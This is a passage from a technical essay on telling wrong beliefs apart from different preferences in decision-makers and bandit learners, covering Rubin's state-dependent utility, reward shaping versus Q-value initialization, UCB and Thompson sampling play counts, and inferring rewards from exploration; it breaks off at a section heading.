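The statistician Herman Rubin showed that the problem arises even under very weak assumptions about rational choice. *Prior Bayes* (Rubin, 2011) dates the result to 1947, though Rubin didn't publish it in full until 1987. As Wechsler (1991) explains in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, Rubin starts from the choices a person makes from each set of options, including random mixtures of them, and requires these choices to be consistent in a few ways. For instance, removing options the person wouldn't have chosen anyway shouldn't change the choice.

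These axioms give a utility function for each known state of the world but don't fix its scale, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number doesn't change what the person would choose in that state. For choices under uncertainty, Rubin adds an axiom equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, which is roughly that someone who prefers a to b in every state should also prefer a when they don't know the state. Overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in each state, or an integral if there are infinitely many states.

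Each weight is a probability multiplied by a scale, and the axioms determine only the product. In the umbrella example, the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 could be probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 with equal scales, or probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 with scales of 0.4 and 1.6. Rubin compares this to making decisions for a group, where there is no general way to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Formally, the same difficulty applies to one person in different states. Adding axioms that separate beliefs from utilities is compatible with his argument, but those axioms need their own defence.

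### Two ways to get the belief back

Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Tsakas's solution is to have his wife bet on which he got instead. She has no reason to care about that if his eventual health is held fixed. Bets that count only if he recovers therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the placebo given that he recovers, and bets that count only if he stays paralysed reveal how likely she thinks it is given that he stays paralysed.

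As an example, say she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo and 30% on the drug. Her bets will show that she gives the placebo a probability of 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. These have to average out to the 0.5 that the doctors announced, which is possible only if her overall probability of recovery is 0.2:

0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 0.5.

By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.1. If the placebo does nothing, this was also her belief before anyone mentioned a trial. The method still assumes that she doesn't care which pill he took, given how he is now, but this is much easier to accept than assuming that she doesn't care how he is.

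The 2021 paper has a simpler test that shows only whether someone's stated probability is too high or too low. After the Democrat gives her forecast, the experimenter offers her a choice of two coin tosses. In the all-or-nothing toss, heads wins her the prize and sends a donation to her candidate's campaign, while tails does neither. In the other toss, she gets the prize or the campaign gets the donation, but not both. The donation makes victory slightly more likely, so if the prize is worth more to her after a victory, she will want the prize and the donation to come together. Choosing the all-or-nothing toss therefore shows that she overstated the candidate's chances.

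These methods recover what a person believes but not whether they ought to believe it, so an observer looking for bias in the person's prior would still need to know what evidence the person had.

### What learning does to the match

The belief–utility identity still holds after the agents learn from data. When an agent sees data D, it multiplies its probability for each state by the likelihood L(D | s), the probability of the data in that state. The agent with beliefs p and utilities u therefore ranks actions by Σ p(s) L(D | s) u(a, s). The agent with beliefs q and rescaled utilities gets the same sum after the q's cancel, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, also credit Rubin with observing that Bayesian decisions depend only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss.

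For example, suppose arm A of a bandit has a known success rate of 0.6, while arm B's rate is either 0.8 or 0.4. The first agent gives the higher rate a probability of 0.75 and values each success at 1, so it values a play of A at 0.6 and a play of B at 0.7. The second agent gives the two rates equal probability, but values each success from either arm at 1.5 if B's rate is 0.8 and at 0.5 if it is 0.4. It therefore assigns the same values to A and B as the first agent. If B then fails once, the probability of the higher rate falls to 0.5 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. Both agents are now indifferent between the arms, which the first values at 0.6 each and the second at 0.45 each. After a second failure, both would prefer A for the next play.

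No amount of data will distinguish these agents if each maximises expected utility. But the twin has a very odd preference, since it values its winnings from either arm three times as much if B is a good machine, even though it never directly observes whether B is good. The wife has a reason to value money differently depending on her husband's health, but it's hard to think of a similar reason for a slot machine player.

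The identity also fails for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler plays whichever arm is best in the state it draws, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by 1.5 or 0.5 doesn't change which arm that is. In the first round, the agent that gives the higher rate a probability of 0.75 plays B three quarters of the time, while its twin plays B half the time.

If we allow only ordinary tastes, such as a fixed liking for one arm, a wrong prior and a different reward come apart as evidence accumulates. We can calculate how quickly this happens when rewards have a normal (Gaussian) distribution with known variance and the prior is normal too. With a prior mean m of weight n₀, and n observations of the arm averaging x̄, the agent's estimate is

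(n₀m + nx̄)/(n₀ + n).

Raising m by d raises this estimate by d · n₀/(n₀ + n), which shrinks with every observation. If the agent instead misreads every reward by c, x̄ rises by c and the estimate rises by c · n/(n₀ + n), which starts at zero and grows towards c. The table gives both increases for an error of 0.2 and a prior weight of 5.

| Observations of the arm (n) | Prior mean too high by 0.2 | Every reward misread by +0.2 | Both errors together |
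|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

The last column is constant because n₀/(n₀ + n) and n/(n₀ + n) add up to 1. An agent with both errors behaves just like one that values the arm 0.2 more and knew this before its first play. The variance of the agent's beliefs depends only on n₀ and n, so neither error affects it, and the match is exact for Thompson sampling as well as for rules that compare averages.

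This fills a gap left by the proof for additive misperception, where the fond agent had to discover its fondness by playing. The combination of errors is also plausible. Someone who misread an arm many times before we started watching will already expect too much from it, by nearly the full amount of the misreading, and so will look like a person who has long known what they like.

### How long a wrong prior lasts

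Take the agent from the beginning, which expects 0.7 from B although its evidence supports 0.5, and suppose that 0.5 is B's true mean. Let it play greedily, always picking the arm with the highest estimate, and let it know that A pays 0.6. With average luck it abandons B once the remaining error is smaller than the gap between the arms. If the gap is Δ, this takes about

n = n₀(d/Δ − 1)

plays. Here d/Δ is 2, so the answer is simply n₀. An agent with a prior weight of 5 switches to A after about five plays and loses 0.5 in total. With a weight of 1,000 it needs about a thousand plays and loses 100, as much as an agent that misreads B permanently would lose in that time. Somebody who watched only those thousand rounds would see the agent stick to B and have no reason to suspect a prior bias.

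The agent that misreads B but has an accurate prior can do well if it is greedy. It expects 0.5 from B, so it keeps playing A and never sees the rewards it would misread. It goes wrong only if it explores enough. With a prior weight of 5, once it has played B more than five times, the misreading adds more than 0.1 to its estimate and B starts to look better than A.

An agent that stops choosing an arm doesn't thereby prove that it was ever mistaken about it. A rational agent could have an accurate prior and a taste for novelty that adds d · n₀/(n₀ + n) to the value of the next play after n plays. If both agents are greedy, or both use Thompson sampling, its choices would match the biased agent's in every round. The exact formula is contrived, but many people enjoy a new song most in the first week. To rule out this explanation, we have to assume that the value of a play doesn't depend on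 how often the agent has made it before.

### Starting values and shaping rewards

A bandit has only one state, because every play leaves the agent facing the same arms. When an agent's actions move it between states, as in a maze, one kind of wrong prior makes it behave permanently as if it had a different reward, and that reward doesn't have to include strange preferences.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values. Each Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s, and the starting values play the role of a prior. Designers who want such an agent to learn faster sometimes pay it extra for making progress, which is called reward shaping. If they do this carelessly, the agent may end up pursuing the extra pay instead of the real goal. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it in 1999. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), and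 for moving from s to s′ the agent receives an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step.

These added rewards leave the best policy unchanged because their discounted total depends only on the starting state. For an agent that goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the total begins with γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and so on. Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

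*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two learners. One receives the shaping rewards and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). The paper proves that if both learners have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts throughout.

The proof is by induction, like the one for additive misperception. At the start neither table has changed. Suppose the changes have matched so far, and both learners now take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′. Q-learning moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards a target, which is r plus γ times the best Q-value in s′. The shaped learner's reward also includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other learner doesn't get this extra reward, but its Q-values are higher than the shaped learner's by Φ(s′)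 in s′ and by Φ(s) in s. This raises its target by γΦ(s′) and the estimate subtracted from it by Φ(s). The gap between target and estimate is therefore the same for both learners, so both make the same change to Q(s, a).

For example, let γ = 0.9, Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 5 and r = 1, and let both learners move halfway to their targets. The shaped learner starts at 0 and has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 3.5, so its Q-value rises to 1.75. The other learner starts at 2 and has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so its Q-value rises to 3.75. Both values rise by 1.75, so they still differ by Φ(s).

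This difference is the same for every action available in s, so it has no effect on a policy that depends only on the differences between a state's Q-values. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include greedy choice and the usual ways of adding randomness to it. A learner that initially overestimates the value of certain states is therefore indistinguishable from one that doesn't but receives extra reward for moving towards those states.

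*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners must go through the same sequence of samples. This requirement is less restrictive than it seems if the question is whether an observer can tell the learners apart. As in the proofs for misperception, equal probabilities at each step give both learners the same distribution of whole histories, so no one has to make them go through the same samples. The result does require a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it doesn't automatically apply to learners that use neural networks.

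The ambiguity does little harm here because both learners have the same best policy, so a helper can recommend it without knowing whether the agent is too optimistic or receives extra reward. The starting values can still slow learning, though. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values keep this growth polynomial.

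Even with a perfect potential, the learner's starting values matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a designer who uses the true value of each state as its potential. Every optimal action then has a shaped value of zero, and every other action has a negative one. If the learner's estimates also start at zero, it can't distinguish an optimal action it has tried from an untried one. Starting the estimates slightly below zero makes an optimal action stand out as soon as the learner tries it.

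Wiewiora's equivalence is of little use in a bandit. A bandit has only one state, so s′ is always s and the shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ(s) for every arm. In the prior, Φ(s) likewise raises every arm's starting value equally. The equivalence therefore covers an agent that is equally over-optimistic about all arms, but not one that is over-optimistic only about arm B. No fixed reward could cover that second agent because, as the decay formula shows, a prior error on B disappears if the agent keeps playing it, while a large enough fixed bonus on B permanently changes which arm is best.

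### Beliefs about where a path leads

When there are several states, an observer can sometimes separate wants from beliefs by comparing paths that end in different places. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. The person compares two short paths. One takes a single step to the left edge, away from the treasure, and the other takes two steps towards it. They prefer the first because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around and the robot will reappear on the right.

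An observer who knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes the person knows it too, will infer that the person places a high reward on the left edge. A robot trained on that reward would go to the edge and never reach the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a path by the rewards along it plus the value V that the person attaches to its final state. V may rest on false beliefs. When they fit rewards and V separately to the person's choices, the left edge gets a high V and no special reward.

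They prove that rewards found in this way rank all possible futures as the person would, if two axioms hold. First, the person's preferences must come from some reward function over states and actions. Second, the person must judge each path by imagining how it would continue, using a fixed picture of the future. The first axiom excludes the kind of taste that causes trouble in the wife's case, because it lets a reward depend on which square the robot is standing on but not on whether the grid really wraps around.

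This method fails in a one-state bandit because every path ends in the same state, so V adds the same amount to each. If a person expects 0.7 from arm B, a choice between imagined plays of A and B will show only that they score B at 0.7. The fitted reward for B will include the mistaken expectation along with any real liking.

### When a wrong prior never gets corrected

In all the formulas above, n counts observations of the arm in question, not rounds of the game. An agent that expects too much from an arm will play it and discover its mistake, but one that expects too little may never play the arm and so never discover its mistake.

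Suppose the agent knows that A has a payoff of 0.6. B has a payoff of 0.8, and the agent's evidence supports that figure, but the agent expects only 0.5. If it is greedy, it plays A in the first round, learns nothing about B, and so plays A again in every later round. For B, n stays at 0 and the error stays at its full size, even if the prior has a weight of only 1. The agent loses 0.2 in every round. A rational agent that correctly expects 0.8 from B but dislikes playing it by 0.3 also chooses A every time, but loses nothing. The two agents make the same choices and receive the same payoffs at every horizon.

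Misperception can't explain this behaviour, since the agent has never played B and so has never misread a reward from it. The remaining explanations are a pessimistic prior and a dislike of B that the agent already knew about, and nothing in the record favours either.

The result depends on the agent being sure about A. If it were still learning about A, a run of bad luck could push its estimate below 0.5 and make it switch to B. In principle, exploration also keeps the effect from being permanent. For instance, UCB1's bonus eventually makes the agent return to any arm it has neglected.

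For Thompson sampling, how long a wrong prior acts like a different reward depends on the prior's weight. If rewards have a variance of 1 and the prior on B has a weight of 5, the agent's draws for B have a standard deviation of about 0.45. It plays B with a probability of 0.41 in the first round and soon learns that its prior is wrong. With a weight of 900, the standard deviation is 0.033, so a draw above 0.6 is three standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 0.00135. The agent would take about 740 rounds on average to try B for the first time, and that play would correct only about 1/900 of the error. Over any realistic period of observation, the agent would appear to avoid B.

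### Wrong compared with what?

A prior can be far from the truth without being biased. Suppose that two agents both expect a success rate of 0.7 from arm B with a prior weight of 20, while the true rate is 0.5. One has played B twenty times and happened to get 14 successes. The other has played it twenty times and got 10, but overestimates the rate anyway. From now on they have the same beliefs and learn in the same way, so their choices have the same distribution. Only the second agent has a prior bias, because its expectation is higher than its evidence supports. The first agent was lucky, but such luck isn't especially rare, since about 6% of agents that try such an arm twenty times will see 14 or more successes.

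Observing the arm's later payoffs shows that both agents were wrong, but not why. To find out why, the observer would have to see what each agent saw before the record began. This is usually impossible with people, because their expectations about food, jobs or strangers come from years of experience that nobody wrote down.

Under some accounts of probability, a prior cannot be biased. Wechsler contrasts Rubin with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a prior expresses a person's own degree of belief and that the person cannot be unaware of it. Rubin thought that a person who satisfies his axioms has a true overall utility but may not know it, so the prior they declare can be wrong. On de Finetti's view, the second agent's 0.7 is what it believes. Calling that a bias requires a standard for how beliefs should follow from evidence. For an agent with no earlier evidence, this standard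 has to include some view about what was reasonable to expect at the start.

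## How do a learner's early choices give the difference away?

Evidence gradually corrects a wrong prior but doesn't change a preference, so an observer can often tell the two apart by watching the agent explore. Misperception is harder to detect, because an agent can only misread the results of arms it plays.

### Three agents on two arms

Suppose arm 1 pays 0 on average and arm 2 pays 0.5. Three greedy agents each have a prior weight of 5 on both arms, and each has something that adds 1 to arm 1:

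- The optimistic agent has a wrong prior and expects 1 from arm 1.
- The fond agent knows that arm 1 pays 0, but gets an extra 1 of enjoyment from every play and knows this too.
- The misreading agent correctly expects 0 from arm 1, but records each of its rewards as 1 higher than it was.

All three correctly expect 0.5 from arm 2. For now, every play returns exactly the arm's mean reward, so luck has no effect. An agent switches arms only if the other one looks strictly better.

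The table shows how each agent values arm 1 after n plays. The decay formulas for the two errors give 5/(5 + n) for the optimistic agent and n/(5 + n) for the misreading agent. Arm 2 stays at 0.50.

| Plays of arm 1 | Optimistic agent | Fond agent | Misreading agent, if made to play arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
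| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The optimistic agent plays arm 1 six times. After five plays the arms are tied, so it stays for one more, and then it moves to arm 2 permanently. The fond agent never leaves arm 1.

The misreading agent starts on arm 2, gets what it expected and stays there. It never plays arm 1, so its bias has no effect, and it makes the same choices as an agent with no bias and no unusual tastes. If somebody made it play arm 1, it would be indifferent between the arms after five plays and prefer arm 1 after six. From then on it would behave like the fond agent.

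The optimistic agent and the fond one are indistinguishable by their choices for the first six rounds. The total variation distance between them is 0 through round six and 1 from round seven on. But the timing of the switch doesn't show how wrong the prior was, because an agent that overestimated arm 1 by only 0.6, with a prior weight of 25, would also leave it after exactly six plays.

If the fond agent had to discover its taste by playing, it would start on arm 2 and stay there, just like the misreading agent.

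### What luck changes

If the rewards are instead normally distributed around their means with a variance of 1, the optimistic agent leaves arm 1 as soon as its total reward from n plays falls below n/2 − 2.5. This takes about six and a half plays on average, but the agent has a 2.3% chance of leaving after a single play and about a 2% chance of still being there after 20. Leaving is also no longer final, since bad luck on arm 2 can send the agent back.

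The fond agent can also leave arm 1 after a run of bad luck. A little under 5% of such agents do so at some point, though most return after poor results from arm 2. The misreading agent is equally likely to leave arm 2 after bad luck, but it usually then stays on arm 1, where it seems to be getting about 1 per play.

Luck can mislead even an unbiased agent. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) note in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* that a greedy learner can permanently abandon the best arm. An observer who sees a greedy agent settle on a poor arm should therefore give some weight to bad luck, especially if the agent tried the better arm only a few times.

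With Thompson sampling the agents also choose at random, so the observer has to compare probabilities. In the first round, the optimistic agent and the fond agent both play arm 1 with probability 0.79. The misreading agent plays it with probability 0.21, so it will soon try the arm without being forced to, and then begin to overrate it.

Suppose the optimistic and fond agents have both played arm 1 six times with average luck and haven't yet tried arm 2. The optimistic agent now plays arm 1 with probability 0.47 and the fond agent with probability 0.82. A single choice of arm 2 triples the odds that the agent is the optimistic one. If these probabilities stayed fixed, an observer would need about nine more rounds on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, whereas one round was enough for greedy agents without luck.

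### Counting plays of the worse arm

Good learning rules keep trying an arm that looks worse, but less and less often. How often depends on the gap Δ between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's.

UCB1 makes this easy to see. It plays the worse arm again when the arm's bonus, √(2 ln t / n), is larger than the gap. (The best arm has a bonus too, but after many plays it is tiny.) By round T the rule has therefore played the worse arm until √(2 ln T / n) equals Δ, which gives

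n = 2 ln T / Δ².

Thompson sampling leads to the same number of plays of the worse arm, but for a different reason. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) analyses it for rewards with a variance of 1. After n plays of the worse arm, the chance of playing it in any given round is roughly e^(−nΔ²/2), so the agent waits about e^(nΔ²/2) rounds before playing it again. The waits grow exponentially with n, and they add up to T when n is about 2 ln T / Δ². Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no rule that performs well on every bandit can average fewer plays than this in the long run.

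At T = 10,000, the formula gives about 74 plays for a gap of 0.5 and about 205 for a gap of 0.3. The formula is only the leading term, the part that dominates as T grows, so actual counts at this horizon can differ noticeably.

A taste for one arm changes the leading term because it changes the gap. If an agent places an extra value of 0.2 on each play of arm 1, the gap in our example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, and the expected number of plays of arm 1 rises from 74 to 205. If the extra value is 1, arm 2 becomes the worse arm, again by 0.5, so its expected number of plays is 74.

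A wrong prior does not change the leading term. Fan and Glynn remark that the prior does not matter asymptotically, and Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves the formula for any normal prior. This is because the agent keeps playing the worse arm, though rarely, so the prior's share of its estimate shrinks to zero.

At realistic horizons the prior still has some effect. Consider a UCB agent that averages its prior with the data and counts the prior's weight as plays when it computes the bonus. If we set the scores of the two arms equal, the optimistic agent's error of 1 with a weight of 5 adds about 19 plays of arm 1 by round 10,000, and the total is still about 19 by round 1,000,000. A taste of 0.2 adds about 131 plays by round 10,000 and 197 by round 1,000,000. An observer should therefore check whether the number of extra plays keeps growing.

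This test can take a very long time if the prior is heavy. With a weight of 100, the same error produces about 264 plays of arm 1 by round 10,000 and 314 by round 1,000,000. The formula gives 205 and 307 for a taste of 0.2, so someone who saw only the million-round totals could easily confuse the error with the taste.

These counts also vary with luck. Fan and Glynn prove that the variance of the regret, like its mean, grows in proportion to ln T. The standard deviation is about 34 plays around a mean of 74 for a gap of 0.5, and about 95 around a mean of 205 for a gap of 0.3, so 110 plays of arm 1 would be unremarkable in either case. But in the long run almost all of this noise comes from the worse arm's rewards, so an observer who sees the payoffs can tell whether the agent was lucky with that arm and allow for it.

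That observer might also use the average payoff as a standard for what the agent should believe. The average tends to be slightly low, because a learner that gets a few bad rewards from an arm stops playing it before they average out. Wang and colleagues calculate that, under UCB rules, this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n for an inferior arm. Ordinary sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect is unlikely to make an accurate agent look biased.

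Play counts are least informative when a taste makes two arms equal to the agent, as a taste of 0.5 for arm 1 would here. Under UCB, the two arms end up with equal shares of the plays, but Han shows that under Thompson sampling the shares stay random however long the agent plays. An observer who saw one arm get 70% of the plays could wrongly conclude that the agent prefers that arm.

The counts show the gap that the agent perceives. If the agent misreads arm 1 by +0.2, the recorded gap is 0.3, so the count has the same distribution as it does for the agent that gets an extra 0.2 from liking arm 1. An observer who knows the true means and sees around 205 plays can rule out a light prior, but still can't tell whether the cause is a taste or a misreading.

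### Turning exploration into reward estimates

Guo and colleagues use an agent's exploration to estimate each arm's mean reward. Their observer sees one run of the agent's choices but not the payoffs, and knows the learning rule and the best arm's mean reward.

Guo and colleagues estimate the gap from when the agent gives up on an arm. They show that solving the formula for the gap, using the number of plays, fails if the observer knows only that the count is of order ln T / Δ². The constant in front may differ between arms, so the error need not shrink as the run gets longer.

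The difference between arms is easiest to infer when the agent uses successive arm elimination. The agent plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is below the best by at least twice the confidence width, which in the standard version is √(2 ln T / n) after n plays of each arm. One round earlier, the difference in averages was still smaller than twice the width, so twice the width when the arm is dropped is a good estimate of the difference. At T = 10,000, an arm dropped after 295 plays must have looked about 0.5 worse than the best.

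A UCB agent never drops an arm, so Guo and colleagues look for the last time it played a less favoured arm before going back to its favourite. The arm's average plus its bonus was then at least as high as the favourite's, and soon afterwards it was lower, so the difference in averages must be close to the difference in bonuses. Suppose that in a run of T = 10,000 rounds, the agent's 62nd play of arm 1 was its last, and it had played arm 2 about 9,000 times by then. The bonuses are 0.545 and 0.045, so the estimated gap is 0.50.

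They prove that the average error of both methods is at most a constant times

√(ln(n√K) / n),

where K is the number of arms and n is the expected number of plays of the arm in question. They also prove a lower limit. For bandits with success rates between 1/4 and 3/4, no method can guarantee an error below 1/16 of 1/√n, whatever rule the agent uses. The two bounds differ only by constants and a logarithm. Someone who saw all the payoffs and averaged them would have an error of order 1/√n too, so with a known learning rule, choices are almost as informative as payoffs.

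The more the agent explores, the better the observer's estimates become. With two arms, the error is roughly proportional to √(Δ / regret), so the observer's error halves when the agent loses four times as much reward. Guo and colleagues found the predicted relationship in simulations with means of 1 and 0.5. They also simulated experiments on battery-charging protocols, with each protocol as an arm and the battery's lifetime as the reward. A UCB rule's choices alone were enough to estimate the lifetimes of protocols it had rejected, and the estimates improved with longer runs.

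The methods work only if the learner's exploration depends on the rewards. An agent that uses explore-then-commit plays arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, or 464 rounds at T = 10,000, and then sticks to the arm with the best average. Its average regret shrinks to zero, but it explores for the same length of time whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.5, so its choices show which arm it prefers but not by how much. The problem is milder if the observer knows the type of rule but not the constant in its confidence width. The estimated gaps are all wrong by the same factor, so the observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind as another.

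For a biased agent, the estimates converge to the gaps in recorded reward, so misreading a reward by +0.2 again looks the same as having a preference worth 0.2. A wrong prior distorts the estimates less, because the method relies on one of the last plays of the arm, when the agent has collected most of its evidence. For the optimistic UCB agent with a prior weight of 5, the estimated gap at T = 10,000 would be about 0.45 instead of 0.5, even though its prior was off by 1.

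### How much data does it take to notice a wrong prior?

A small error in a learner's prior leaves almost no trace in a short record of its choices. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) compares two Thompson sampling agents, one with the correct prior and one with an incorrect prior. It proves that after H rounds, the total variation distance between the agents' histories is at most 2H times the distance between their priors.

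The proof adds up the differences between the two agents' choice probabilities round by round. Given the same history, these probabilities differ in each round by no more than the agents' posteriors do. Averaged over histories, the distance between the posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors, so the total over H rounds is at most 2H times the distance between the priors. The histories in the theorem include the rewards, so the limit also applies to an observer who sees them.

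The theorem averages over worlds drawn from the correct prior, but our example has fixed means of 0 and 0.5. For normal priors that differ only in the mean of one arm, we can adapt the argument to any fixed world. The two posteriors only get closer as data come in, so each round contributes at most the original distance. The limit is therefore H times that distance.

Suppose the prior mean for arm 1 is too high by 0.01, with a weight of 5. The distance between the wrong prior and the right one is about 0.009, so after ten rounds the distance between the histories is at most 0.09. An observer who starts from even odds could then correctly guess which agent they were watching at most 54.5% of the time. For an error of 0.1, the limit on the distance after ten rounds is about 0.89, so an observer might guess well. For the optimistic agent's error of 1, the limit no longer restricts the distance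 after the first round.

An error this hard to notice also loses the agent little reward. If each history is nearly as likely under one prior as under the other, the two agents' expected rewards must be nearly equal too. Simchowitz and colleagues put the difference at no more than 2H²εB, where H is the number of rounds, ε is the distance between the priors, and B is the largest possible difference between the arms' means. With ε = 0.001, B = 1 and ten rounds, the agent with the wrong prior loses at most 0.2 in total expected reward.

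A poor prior can increase a learner's worst-case regret. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies an agent that chooses between two arms and considers only two possible worlds. If the agent gives the true world a small probability p, its worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, the regret is of order √((1 − p)T). Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the worst-case regret ten times larger, and raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes it ten times smaller.

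In the bad case, arm 2 succeeds half the time in both worlds, so the agent learns only from playing arm 1. Arm 1 is slightly better than arm 2 in the true world and slightly worse in the other. An agent that gives the true world a probability of 1% plays arm 1 in about 1% of rounds at first. In Liu and Li's example with T = 10,000, arm 1 succeeds about 53.5% of the time, so each of these plays provides very little evidence. For a long time, the agent looks as if it dislikes arm 1.

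This is compatible with Fan and Glynn's remark that the prior does not matter, because they hold the gap fixed as the number of rounds grows, which eventually gives the agent enough evidence to overcome any normal prior. Liu and Li shrink the gap as the number of rounds grows, so the agent is still undecided at the end of the run. People who try a few restaurants or a few jobs are probably closer to the second situation. Someone who observes a short run can then miss a small error and mistake a large one for a preference.

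### When the observer doesn't know the learning rule

Most of these methods require the observer to know the learning rule, which someone observing people usually won't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. With that assumption, an observer can identify the best action but not how much better it is than the others.

The proof of this limit uses a learner that plays arm 1 in every round. With two arms, this learner has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5. The observer sees the same choices either way. The two sets of rewards, treated as points in a plane, are about 0.71 apart, so any guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. If the observer guesses in every round, the error in the worse case averages at least 0.35 per round, so the total error grows in proportion to T.

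Guo and colleagues get around this result because their observer knows that the agent uses UCB or arm elimination. If a UCB agent played only arm 1 for thousands of rounds, the observer could learn something about arm 2. But a learner known only to have vanishing regret might have picked arm 1 by a lucky guess.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if the learner is noisily optimal and its estimates converge to the true rewards. Such a learner picks each arm with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its current estimate of the arm's reward and β measures how consistent its choices are. If β is 2 and one arm's reward is 0.5 higher than the other's, the learner eventually plays the better arm 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. An observer who knows β can recover the gap by computing ln(0.73/0.27)/2, which is about 0.5. If the learner's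 total estimation error over T rounds grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error per round shrinks to zero.

These learners' behavior is easy to interpret because they never stop making mistakes. In the example, the learner loses about 0.13 per round forever, so it doesn't have vanishing regret. The analysis also assumes that each action always gives the same reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave random rewards as an open question.

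They don't consider learners that record their rewards wrongly, so the following is an inference, not something they prove. An observer who copies such a learner finds the arm with the highest recorded mean, which may not be the best arm. The observer's estimates of reward sizes also reflect the recorded rewards rather than the true ones. If a noisily optimal learner records arm 1's rewards as 0.2 too high, the observer would recover the recorded gap of 0.3 and have no reason to doubt it.

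A wrong prior is less of a problem for an observer who copies the learner. If the learner explores enough to correct the prior, average regret measured in delivered payoffs also shrinks to zero, and the observer eventually finds the arm that is best for the agent.

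## What separates the two when more watching does not?

When two explanations predict the same choices, observing more choices of the same kind cannot separate them. The observer can instead find out what the arms pay, watch the agent in a different environment, or change the outcomes it gets. Each method rules out some explanations, but none on its own separates an agent that misjudges what an arm pays by a fixed amount from one that values the arm itself by that amount. Changing outcomes can, however, expose an agent that discounts evidence against its own beliefs.

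### Knowing what the arms pay

An observer who sees the payoffs can rule out an unbiased agent in a different world, and rough knowledge of the payoffs is sometimes enough. The earlier agent, which reads 75% of successes and 15% of failures as successes, explores two arms whose success rates differ by 0.10 as if they differed by 0.06. An observer might never see a payoff but know the learning rule and know that the arms of such machines always differ by at least 0.10. This observer can conclude that the agent is not an unbiased one that cares only about payoffs, because such an agent would not keep exploring that much. The observer still can't tell whether the agent misreads its winnings or enjoys only some of them.

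To separate those two, the observer needs cases where it already knows what the agent wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that any method for inferring rewards must either assume how wants lead to behaviour or learn this from data. Its own method learns this from demonstrations paired with known rewards. In a bandit task, people might first play for money on machines that give them nothing else to like or dislike, which would show how they misread payoffs. If they misread other things in the same way, which their later choices can't confirm, the observer can subtract the error and treat the rest as preference.

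*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) shows that an observer can learn an agent's memory limit by watching alone if it knows enough beforehand. The simulated agent sees an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and must remember it to turn into the matching arm at the top. A forgetful agent acts sensibly on false memories, so it sometimes turns the wrong way. The observer keeps a set of candidate memory limits, simulates what an agent with each limit might now remember, and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the latest move. This method recovers the true limit in fewer than 100 steps.

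But the observer in this experiment knows the maze, sees what the agent sees, and has the right model of how memories decay. The observer also needs to know the agent's goal to predict the agent's moves. The method can therefore distinguish a very forgetful agent from a slightly forgetful one, but not from an agent that likes the wrong arm of the maze.

### Moving the agent to other environments

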